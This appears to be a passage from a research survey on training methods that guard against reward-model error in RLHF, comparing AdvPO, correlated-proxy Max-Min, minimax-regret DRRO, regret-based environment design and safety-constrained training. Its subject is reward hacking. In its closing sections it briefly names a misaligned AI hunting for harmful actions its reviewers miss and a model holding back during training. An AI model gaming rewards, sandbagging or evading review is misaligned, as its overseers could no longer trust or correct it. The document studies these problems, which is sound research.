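AdvPO, which Ono and colleagues used as a shared-adversary baseline for SignCert-PO, applies this approach to language models. Zhang and colleagues take φ from the reward model's last layer and build M by summing φφᵀ over every answer in the preference data and adding a small multiple of the identity matrix. An answer unlike those in the data then has a large U(φ). The calculation needs only one reward model, but its justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

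In tests with a gold reward, U's correlation with the gap between proxy and gold rewards was 0.98 on Anthropic's dialogue data and 0.99 on TL;DR. The corresponding correlations for disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models were 0.79 and −0.59. The result is encouraging, but both U and the reward gap generally rose during training, which alone would produce a high correlation.

The matrix M also overstates how much information the comparisons contain. If both answers in every training pair are long, M will indicate plenty of data on length, even though the comparisons contain no information about whether people prefer long answers. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by building their matrix from the differences between the two answers in each pair.

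AdvPO lets the adversary pick one weight vector w from the ellipsoid and trains the policy to maximize

average reward of its answers − average reward of reference answers − KL penalty,

with both averages calculated under w. The references can be any acceptable answers, such as those that annotators preferred. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus the references' average, the adversary lowers the objective by b × U(g). It can do nothing when the two averages match, because an error in w then affects both equally. If the references in the formality example had average features of (1, 0), even the remaining penalty of 0.1b would disappear.

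In training, this amounts to adjusting each answer's reward by

−b × φᵀM⁻¹g / U(g).

An answer loses reward if it moves the policy's average further from the references in a poorly covered direction, and gains reward if it moves the average back. Zhang and colleagues add the references to keep the adversary from being too pessimistic, which they note works only if the references are reasonably good.

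With a gold reward and no KL penalty, ordinary training over-optimized on both datasets, but AdvPO kept the gold reward high. Zhang and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on human preferences and compared their answers on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and human annotators decided the pairs it judged inconsistently or called a tie. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

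| Opponent | Dialogue, won | Dialogue, lost | TL;DR, won | TL;DR, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| Ordinary training with references | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| Separate penalties based on U | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Separate penalties from three 7B reward models | 29.3 | 21.9 | 60 | 33 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

AdvPO beats every opponent in these comparisons, but much of its success comes from the references. On TL;DR, its lead over ordinary training shrinks from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also uses them. AdvPO differs from the separate penalties in both its shared adversary and its use of references. On TL;DR, full AdvPO beat AdvPO without references by 57 points and the separate penalties by 37. A shared adversary alone therefore looks no better than separate ones on that task, although it looks slightly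 better on dialogue. The TL;DR comparison is rough because it used only 100 posts. AdvPO also trailed SignCert-PO in every setting that Ono and colleagues tested.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

An ellipsoid requires a list of features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead links the errors through a single number, the correlation between the true reward and the proxy. It takes the idea from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes in ordinary traffic because the two correlate there. The 2024 paper defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns.

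Liu and colleagues let the adversary pick any reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. If the proxy and the true reward are both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, every function in the set has the form

r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z has the same mean and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses only Z.

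To find the worst Z, let L be the frequency with which the trained policy takes a given action in a given situation, divided by the reference policy's frequency. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. If p is the trained policy's average proxy reward, then p² of this divergence comes from changes in behaviour that follow the proxy. The adversary cannot exploit these changes, because Z is uncorrelated with the proxy. It makes Z low where the remaining changes have made behaviour more frequent, and high where they have made it less frequent. The result is

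worst-case value = r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount if the true reward is in the set and the policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does.

Suppose the average proxy reward is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 2, so that √(χ² − p²) is 1. At a correlation of r = 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the policy may be worse than the reference. At r = 0.8, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which guarantees an improvement. The bound changes sign at about r = 0.71.

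A smaller change in the same direction would not make the bound positive at r = 0.6. For example, using the trained policy in half of all episodes and the reference policy in the rest would halve p and divide the divergence by four, giving a bound of −0.1. For the bound to be positive, the policy has to change in ways that the proxy explains better.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes p − λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) on the scale used here. ORPO penalizes the whole change in behaviour, including the part that follows the proxy. Liu and colleagues' Max-Min objective does not penalize that part, but it gives the proxy less weight when r is low.

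Liu and colleagues say that linking the errors keeps the adversary from making the reward as bad as possible everywhere at once. But the standard deviation is fixed only overall, so the adversary can concentrate the errors on rare events. If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 steps, Z can be about −100 for that action. At r = 0.6, the action's true reward could then be about 80 standard deviations below average.

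### Experiments in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO in five environments with known reward-hacking problems:

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards speed, but the true reward depends on commute time.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy for a lockdown policy leaves out political cost.
- **Glucose:** the proxy for insulin dosing measures patient cost instead of the health risk from blood sugar.
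- **Tomato:** an agent waters tomatoes in a grid, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **RLHF:** a reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

The rewards in the table are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0, and the worst-case values leave out behaviour never seen under the reference policy.

| Environment | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
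|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.71 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has the better worst-case value in every environment, as expected, since it was trained on that value. ORPO earns more true reward in three of the five environments, including RLHF. This comparison favours ORPO because its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which no developer could do in practice. In Pandemic, ORPO does worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking, while Max-Min does better.

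Most of Max-Min's lead in true reward in Pandemic and Glucose comes from a better estimate of L. Both methods estimate L by training a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and Liu and colleagues trained this network for longer than the original ORPO did. When they gave ORPO the same extra training, its true reward rose to 1.18 in Pandemic and 6,300 in Glucose, nearly or exactly matching Max-Min.

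Every worst-case value in the table is negative, while the reference policy's is exactly 0, because its average proxy reward is 0 and it has no divergence from itself. A developer who cared only about this objective would have done better not to train. Training evidently stopped far from the best policy under the objective, and the bound doesn't certify any of these policies. Yet all five Max-Min policies earned more true reward than the reference policy did. The objective was over-conservative in these tasks because it guarded against rewards much worse than the real ones.

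A narrower uncertainty set gave better results. Linear Max-Min limits the adversary to sums of known features with nonnegative weights. It earned a true reward of 16.46 in Traffic, close to ORPO's, and 3.65 in Pandemic, the highest of any method there. Its worst-case values within the narrower set were also positive, at 0.20 and 0.65. This is good evidence for the original argument, since the advantage comes from ruling out reward functions that nobody could plausibly hold.

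However, the advantage depends on the adversary having the right features. When it could also use features that appear only in the true reward, such as political cost, the two values fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### Behaviour outside the reference policy's experience

The correlation doesn't limit the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so any chance of such behaviour makes the worst-case value infinitely bad. Liu and colleagues found that, in Traffic, such behaviour made up 0.04 percent of ORPO's behaviour and none of Max-Min's.

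In Tomato, the ranking of ORPO with the extra training against Max-Min depends on how bad unfamiliar behaviour could be. ORPO had a better worst-case value on familiar behaviour (−1.09, against −1.37 for Max-Min), but it showed unfamiliar behaviour three times as often. Max-Min ranks higher only if the worst unfamiliar action has a value below about −13,500.

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the limit formally exists for RLHF. But the limit allows rewards thousands of standard deviations below average for an answer that the reference model would give once in 100 million attempts. The adversary will therefore treat novel answers much the same whether they are excellent or terrible.

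Supporters can reply that caution is right where no evidence exists, and that a developer who wants to explore further can choose a broader reference policy. They can also set a lower bound on the reward, since human ratings have a lowest possible score. With the ellipsoid, the same weights apply to all answers, so data on familiar answers also limit the reward of new ones. The multiple of the identity matrix in AdvPO's M keeps that limit finite even in directions with no data. This works only to the extent that the features mean the same thing on new answers.

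### Choosing the correlation

The developer must also choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in every environment except RLHF. Only 13 of the 36 resulting averages beat the reference policy on true reward. In Traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did, and in Pandemic and Glucose, only values of 0.7 or more did. In Tomato, the unscaled true reward was 8.24 at r = 0.4 and 0.16 at r = 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

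Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case value of the trained policy, which requires no access to the true reward. The values they chose beat the reference policy in all five environments, so choosing r may be manageable. They recommend starting with a moderate r when nothing better is known, but a moderate r would have failed in Pandemic and Glucose.

A sounder approach, which they also suggest, is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and estimate the correlation directly. In the example where the bound changes sign at 0.71, an estimate of 0.75 from 100 independent labels would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.82, so the policy could be better or worse than the reference. With 1,000 labels, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.78, and every value in it would guarantee an improvement. A real study would need more labels than this because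 steps from the same episode are not independent.

Even with the right correlation, the guarantee covers only the average, so some answers can be bad while the bound is positive. The developer can add a separate limit for answers that would be unacceptable however good the average is, and still use the global adversary for errors shared across prompts.

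## The case for guarding against regret instead of low reward

Replacing a per-example adversary with a global one rules out combinations of errors that cannot happen together. But the policy can still become too cautious because some situations go badly whatever it does. An adversary that minimizes reward will pick those situations, so training concentrates on cases where there is little to gain. An adversary that maximizes regret avoids this, because regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward attainable in the same situation.

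*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. A developer must estimate the average of a quantity and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. In a steady population, the quantity is always 0.1. In a noisy one, it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its average is 0.5. The loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, steady population | Loss, noisy population | Worst loss | Worst regret |
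|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The estimate of 0.3 is 0.2 away from both populations' averages, while 0.6 is 0.5 away from the steady population's average. Regret favours 0.3, but the worst-case loss favours 0.6, because noise adds 0.25 to every loss in the noisy population and the adversary picks that population for both estimates.

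### Regret on a single prompt

Wang, Liu and Blanchet's method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), applies this idea to reward models. It chooses the policy π that minimizes

max over rewards r in the uncertainty set of [ best average reward of any policy under r − average reward of π under r ].

The developer has to choose π before knowing r, while the rival policy may be the best one for that r.

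Worst-case regret is often much harder to compute than worst-case value. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that computing it is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently) when a model learns from several data sources under general convex constraints. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the policy, the rival and the reward errors can all vary freely from prompt to prompt. The problem then splits into a separate one for each prompt, by the interchange argument described earlier. The worst-case-value objective that they compare with DRRO splits in the same way, so the two adversaries act at the same level with the same budget and differ only in that one maximizes regret and the other minimizes value.

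The budget δ limits the total change to the rewards of all answers to a prompt. An adversary that minimizes value spends it all on the policy's likeliest answer, which leaves

average proxy reward − δ × largest probability.

An adversary that maximizes regret can also spend everything on one answer, but it *raises* that answer's reward. If it adds δ to answer i, a rival that always gives answer i earns rᵢ + δ. The policy gives that answer with probability πᵢ, so it gains only δπᵢ, and its regret is

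rᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ) − average proxy reward.

The adversary therefore picks the answer with the largest rᵢ − δπᵢ, which tends to be a high-scoring answer that the policy rarely gives.

Suppose a prompt has three answers with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2.

| Probabilities of the three answers | Average proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
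| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The even split has the best worst-case value of any policy, and the 75–25 split has the lowest worst-case regret. Wang and colleagues find the regret solution with a "water-filling" rule. They set a threshold t so that the amounts by which rewards exceed it add up to δ. Each answer below the top one gets a probability of (rᵢ − t)/δ if its reward exceeds t and zero otherwise, and the top answer gets the rest. Here t is 1.5, because the two rewards exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The second answer therefore gets 0.5/2, or 0.25. In other cases the threshold has to be higher, because hedging down to the original threshold would lose more proxy reward than it is worth.

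The two solutions differ in how they use the proxy's scores. The penalty in the worst-case value depends only on the largest probability, so the best policy divides its probability evenly among the top few answers. If the second answer's reward were anywhere between 1 and 3, that policy would still split evenly between the top two, while the regret solution would raise the second answer's share steadily from zero to one half over that range. With a budget of 20, the value solution gives each of the original three answers a third of the probability. The regret solution gives them 40, 35 and 25 percent, so it keeps the proxy's ranking even when the budget is large.

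### When the ranking is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that the DRRO policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy, at any budget, if the proxy ranks the answers to the prompt correctly, even if its scores are wrong.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a developer who knew the ranking was right wouldn't need to hedge. If the true rewards in the example are 3, 2 and 0, always giving the top answer earns 3, the DRRO policy earns 2.75 and the even split earns 2.5. If the proxy swaps the top two answers, the even split still earns 2.5, but DRRO earns 2.25 and always giving the answer the proxy ranks first earns 2. The theorem shows that DRRO loses less reward to hedging when the proxy's ranking is right, but it doesn't cover the ranking errors that a developer would want to hedge against.

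The even split has the highest worst-case regret in the table because the first answer might really be worth 5, in which case the policy would earn 3.5 when it could have earned 5. That is a missed gain, and no user receives a worse answer than the proxy predicted. Regret counts missed gains the same as losses, which makes sense for essay quality but less sense when the developer mainly wants to avoid harmful answers.

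Regret also depends on which models the developer allows for comparison. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between three models, shown here using 0.01 for a small difference they leave unspecified.

| Model | Loss, population 1 | Loss, population 2 | Worst regret | Worst regret without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | – |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

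With all three available, B has slightly lower regret than C, although C is far better on population 2 and almost as good on population 1. If the developer removes A, which is not the best option under either objective, C has the lower regret. C has the lowest worst-case loss either way, and Agarwal and Zhang call it arguably the right choice.

DRRO can also reduce the effect of reward errors on answers that the reward model's data barely cover. If the policy and its rival give such an answer equally often, the error in its reward cancels out of the regret, much as it does with AdvPO's reference answers. Wang and colleagues derive an error bound for DRRO that depends on how much the best policy differs from its plausible rivals, whereas their bound for worst-case value depends on the best policy's total exposure to poorly covered answers. The DRRO bound is tighter when the rivals resemble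 the best policy, but it can be looser when a plausible rival relies heavily on a poorly covered answer that the best policy avoids.

### Testing DRRO on a language model

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues estimate the adversary's choice from 16 sampled answers to each prompt. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and add a bonus for answers that score well but have low probability. A "hard" variant gives the whole bonus to the sampled answer with the largest rᵢ − δπᵢ. A "soft" variant spreads the bonus over the group, and its best version also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the initial model.

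The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and none of the methods used a KL penalty. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of held-out pairs of answers. The table shows each method's highest gold reward during training, as a gain over the initial policy, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards.

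| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The best version of DRRO beats GRPO by 0.16 and worst-case value by 0.64. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guarding against regret instead of low reward, because the worst-case-value method also used a fixed budget. The hard variant of DRRO may be a closer match, and it still beats worst-case value by 0.38. Worst-case value also did worse than GRPO, which has no adversary, and this supports the claim that guarding against low reward was over-conservative here.

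But the hard variant, the most direct translation of the theory, also did worse than plain GRPO, possibly in part because its bonus is so large. At the default fixed budget, one answer in each group of 16 receives 40 extra points, while the average proxy reward had risen by less than 3 points when each method peaked. After GRPO rescales the rewards, that answer has a large positive advantage and the other 15 have nearly equal negative ones, so training loses most of the information in their scores. DRRO's success therefore depends on softening the adversary's choice and adjusting its budget, as well as on regret.

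Those adjustments relied on the gold model. Wang and colleagues describe calibrating the starting budget by scoring a pilot set of answers with both the proxy and the gold model, and tuning the other settings on gold scores. They tried 20 combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing budget, and describe no similar search for the competing methods. A developer could use human ratings for the pilot set instead, but would need enough of them to measure the proxy's errors.

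They also repeated the comparison with a weaker proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6 percent of pairs, and a stronger one, which agreed on 95.2 percent. DRRO's advantage was clearer with the weaker proxy. The methods gave similar results with the stronger one, even though it comes closest to satisfying the ranking theorem's assumption, so the benefits in these experiments must come largely from something the theorem doesn't describe.

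### Finding the situations that reveal a wrong goal

A regret-maximizing adversary can also pick situations instead of reward functions. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) developed this approach for reinforcement learning. The adversary supplies training environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses minimax regret against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one of every 1,000 training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses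 at most 0.001 in average reward. Training is rarely precise enough to correct such a small loss. If the cheese is elsewhere in most mazes after deployment, the mouse will fail in most of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the training error, and that minimizing worst-case regret prevents it. An agent that sees the whole maze can in principle behave optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, so its average regret over any mix of those mazes is also at most 0.01.

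Minimizing reward would not give the same protection, because the adversary could choose mazes in which walls block off the cheese. Every policy earns zero in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing. In experiments with this kind of adversary, about 80 percent of the mazes it stored for the corner task under most training mixes were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so an adversary with accurate regret estimates gains nothing by choosing it.

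The main experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with two regret-based methods. One stores the random mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other, called ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored mazes. Both methods need to know the best possible score in a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried estimating it from the agent's highest score so far in that maze, and computing it exactly with a search algorithm.

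Ordinary training taught the agent the right goal in the corner task only when revealing mazes made up about 10 percent of the mix. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. Ordinary training was less robust on this task after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

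The third task shows how much depends on the regret estimate. The mouse collects keys to open chests, and the wrong goal is to gather more keys than it can use. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own highest score. Chests were scarce in the mazes that would reveal the wrong goal, so the agent seldom got a high score by chance, and the estimate understated its regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that current estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and proposes a better one based on the agent's negative advantages. Another option is to replace regret with "learnability", which is p(1 − p) for an agent that succeeds with probability p. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*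 (2026) points out that this score is zero for any environment the agent has not yet solved, including difficult ones that it could learn to solve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the reward is correct in the rare mazes. Their results support using regret to find neglected situations, but they are not evidence about DRRO's problem, in which the reward may be wrong.

### Regret that no policy can reduce

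The guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe everything it needs to know. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm and no clue about which arm it is. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy given the goal's location would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't lower it.

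Suppose the adversary may also pick ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. An agent that fails in all of them has a regret of only 0.9, so the adversary keeps picking T-mazes. The agent can therefore reach the lowest possible worst-case regret without learning to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

In another test, the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. It earns 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one, but these rewards are ten times larger when the adversary hides the answer. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible gives only 2. The regret-based method trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers, and the agent failed when it could see the correct lever.

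Beukman and colleagues propose a repair that minimizes regret in stages:

1. Find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and note which environments the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for everything it could observe in those environments.
3. Remove those environments from the adversary's options and minimize the worst-case regret over the rest.
4. Repeat until no environments remain.

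They prove that the final policy keeps the original worst-case guarantee and that no stage raises the worst regret over the remaining environments. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, chose the correct lever every time it was visible. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with the ordinary regret method in a walking task where the adversary could instead demand an action the agent had no way to guess.

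The repair requires knowing which observations could occur in which environments, and Beukman and colleagues say this may be impractical. They designed their tests to contain irreducible regret, but say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because current methods use imperfect regret estimates. For example, an estimate that understates the regret in a T-maze makes the adversary less likely to get stuck there. Better estimates helped in the cheese tasks, where one policy could do well in every maze, but they could make stagnation worse when some regret is irreducible.

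Irreducible regret also exists in DRRO. In the example with three answers, no policy can bring the worst-case regret below 0.75. But DRRO averages regret over prompts and its adversary can't change how often each prompt appears, so an ambiguous prompt doesn't take training away from the others. A group adversary that maximized regret could change how often each group appears. If one group's requests were too vague for any model to answer well, the adversary could keep training focused on that group and away from groups that the model could still learn to serve.

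## Whether good results on some cases can make up for harm on others

A global objective lets a good answer to one user offset a bad answer to another, whether the adversary minimizes reward or maximizes regret. A per-example adversary doesn't prevent this, because the objective still averages the worst cases. For example, a policy with worst-case values of 10 on one prompt and −4 on another scores 3. Preventing the offset requires a per-example *guarantee*, a limit that every answer has to meet on its own.

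### When an average is enough

Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that average performance is all that matters in a "low-stakes" setting, where no small number of decisions matters much and developers can collect new data and retrain long before the damage adds up. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) formally define a setting as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most that any one decision can change total utility and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most a constant times ρk√T.

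The argument starts with a history in which the system makes every decision as an aligned system would, then replaces those decisions with the system's actual ones, one at a time from the first. Each replacement adds the damage that decision would do if the system behaved well from then on, and these amounts sum to the whole gap between the aligned history and the actual one. This sum is called regret in online learning theory. Gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps regret below a constant times ρ√T if the loss is convex and the system is trained on each decision before it makes the next.

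If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the total loss is at most 100 over 10,000 decisions (0.01 per decision) and at most 1,000 over a million (0.001 per decision). If the users change, the system does badly for a while and training then corrects it, so the developer does not need an adversary to prepare for the change.

The bound isn't proved for neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Christiano replies that if gradient descent misses the best model, it limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This comparison is reasonable for a developer choosing between models, but less so for one choosing between a model and human staff, who may do better than any model that training can find.

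The perfect objective is a bigger problem, because nobody can compute the utility of a decision whose effects appear years later. Training has to rely on estimates. Christiano also concedes that a low-stakes world can go badly wrong if it deteriorates in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. He proposed the low-stakes setting as a part of alignment worth solving first, and did not claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

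Buhl and colleagues sketch a deployment meant to tolerate a small share of errors, even if each one is as harmful as possible. An AI agent does research in an offline datacentre that its developers regularly reset, and training continues throughout. The adversary has a shared budget of errors to place across the agent's actions. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and errs on at most 0.1 percent of them, that budget is ten errors. The deployment is then safe if a disaster takes 50 coordinated bad actions, but not if a single one is enough. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way, partly because nobody knows how to show that a model isn't holding back during training.

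### When one failure is too many

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that bounds like Christiano's assume that every mistake is recoverable. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Its average loss of 0.01 meets the bound above, but it has practically no chance of avoiding catastrophe. To have a 99 percent chance of avoiding it, the agent's risks must add up to about 1 percent, an average of one in a million per decision.

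Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, instead of adding up rewards as the usual theory does. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and they want its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. In general, this is impossible unless the agent asks constantly. It becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea, with an agent that acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in others.

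This objective is much stricter than an average, but it doesn't limit each decision separately. A risk of 1 in 1,000 on one decision is acceptable if the others carry almost none.

Setting the total is hard. Aerospace engineers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment researchers can't calculate against a similar target, because they lack base rates, systems that stay the same, and a workable list of possible failures. Testing alone won't provide the number either, since even 3,000 independent trials without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

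### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who reject averaging results across cases often say that safety work should assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris's 2021 essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for doing so, and these reasons support different choices of adversary.

The best reason to use a per-example adversary is that a real opponent is optimizing against the developer. An attacker may tailor each request, or a misaligned AI may search for the one harmful action that its reviewers will miss. The rarity of such actions doesn't protect the developer, because the opponent is looking for them. But if the opponent has to commit to one attack in advance, this reason supports only a global adversary.

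Nobody plants errors in a reward model to do harm, but training searches each prompt separately for answers that the model overrates. This justifies extra caution about answers whose reward is uncertain, but not the assumption that the true reward function changes from prompt to prompt.

A different reason is that training might produce a misaligned model simply because most of the models it could find are misaligned. Shlegeris notes that if half of them were aligned, the chance of a good outcome would be half, since gradient descent doesn't favor misaligned models. The developer therefore needs to estimate the odds of getting an aligned model. If a developer uses an adversary here at all, it should be a global one, since a training run produces one model whose flaws apply everywhere.

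Researchers also assume the worst case to find a solution that works in general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones. A per-example adversary can serve as the worst case when examples share a choice, but not when they share a budget, because the global adversary is then harsher.

Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios, because work makes the most difference there. Each scenario is a single state of the world, so this reasoning supports a global adversary. Planners' general tendency to be too optimistic also supports one, because it calls for a single correction to all their estimates.

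Shlegeris's remaining reason is that we may have to avoid every one of many unlikely dangers. With 100 independent dangers of 1 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 63 percent. This is a good reason to deal with each danger separately and add up the risks, as Plaut and colleagues do, but not to plan for all 100 occurring together.

### Average limits in safety training

Developers face the same choice when they train a model to avoid harmful answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set the pattern for much later work. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, where a cost above zero means that an answer is unsafe. The policy maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit d. In training, each answer earns

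reward − λ × (cost − d),

and the price λ rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough.

Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, and 90 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 while the other 10 have a cost of +9. The average is zero, so the policy meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. Since λ is the same for all answers, making a safe answer safer improves the objective as much as making a harmful one less harmful by the same amount.

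Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting harmful ones in an average. They started one experiment with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it to keep the average below that limit made it no safer.

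RePO replaces the cost with max(cost, 0). The 90 safe answers in the example then count as zero, and the ten harmful ones give an average of 0.9. For answers that are already safe, training improves only helpfulness, while for the rest it weighs helpfulness against harm. The weight on harm keeps rising as long as any answers are unsafe, up to a cap.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies direct preference optimization to safety and helpfulness in turn.

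| Model and method | Average cost | Safe by cost model (%) | Safe by GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 | +2.90 |
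| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

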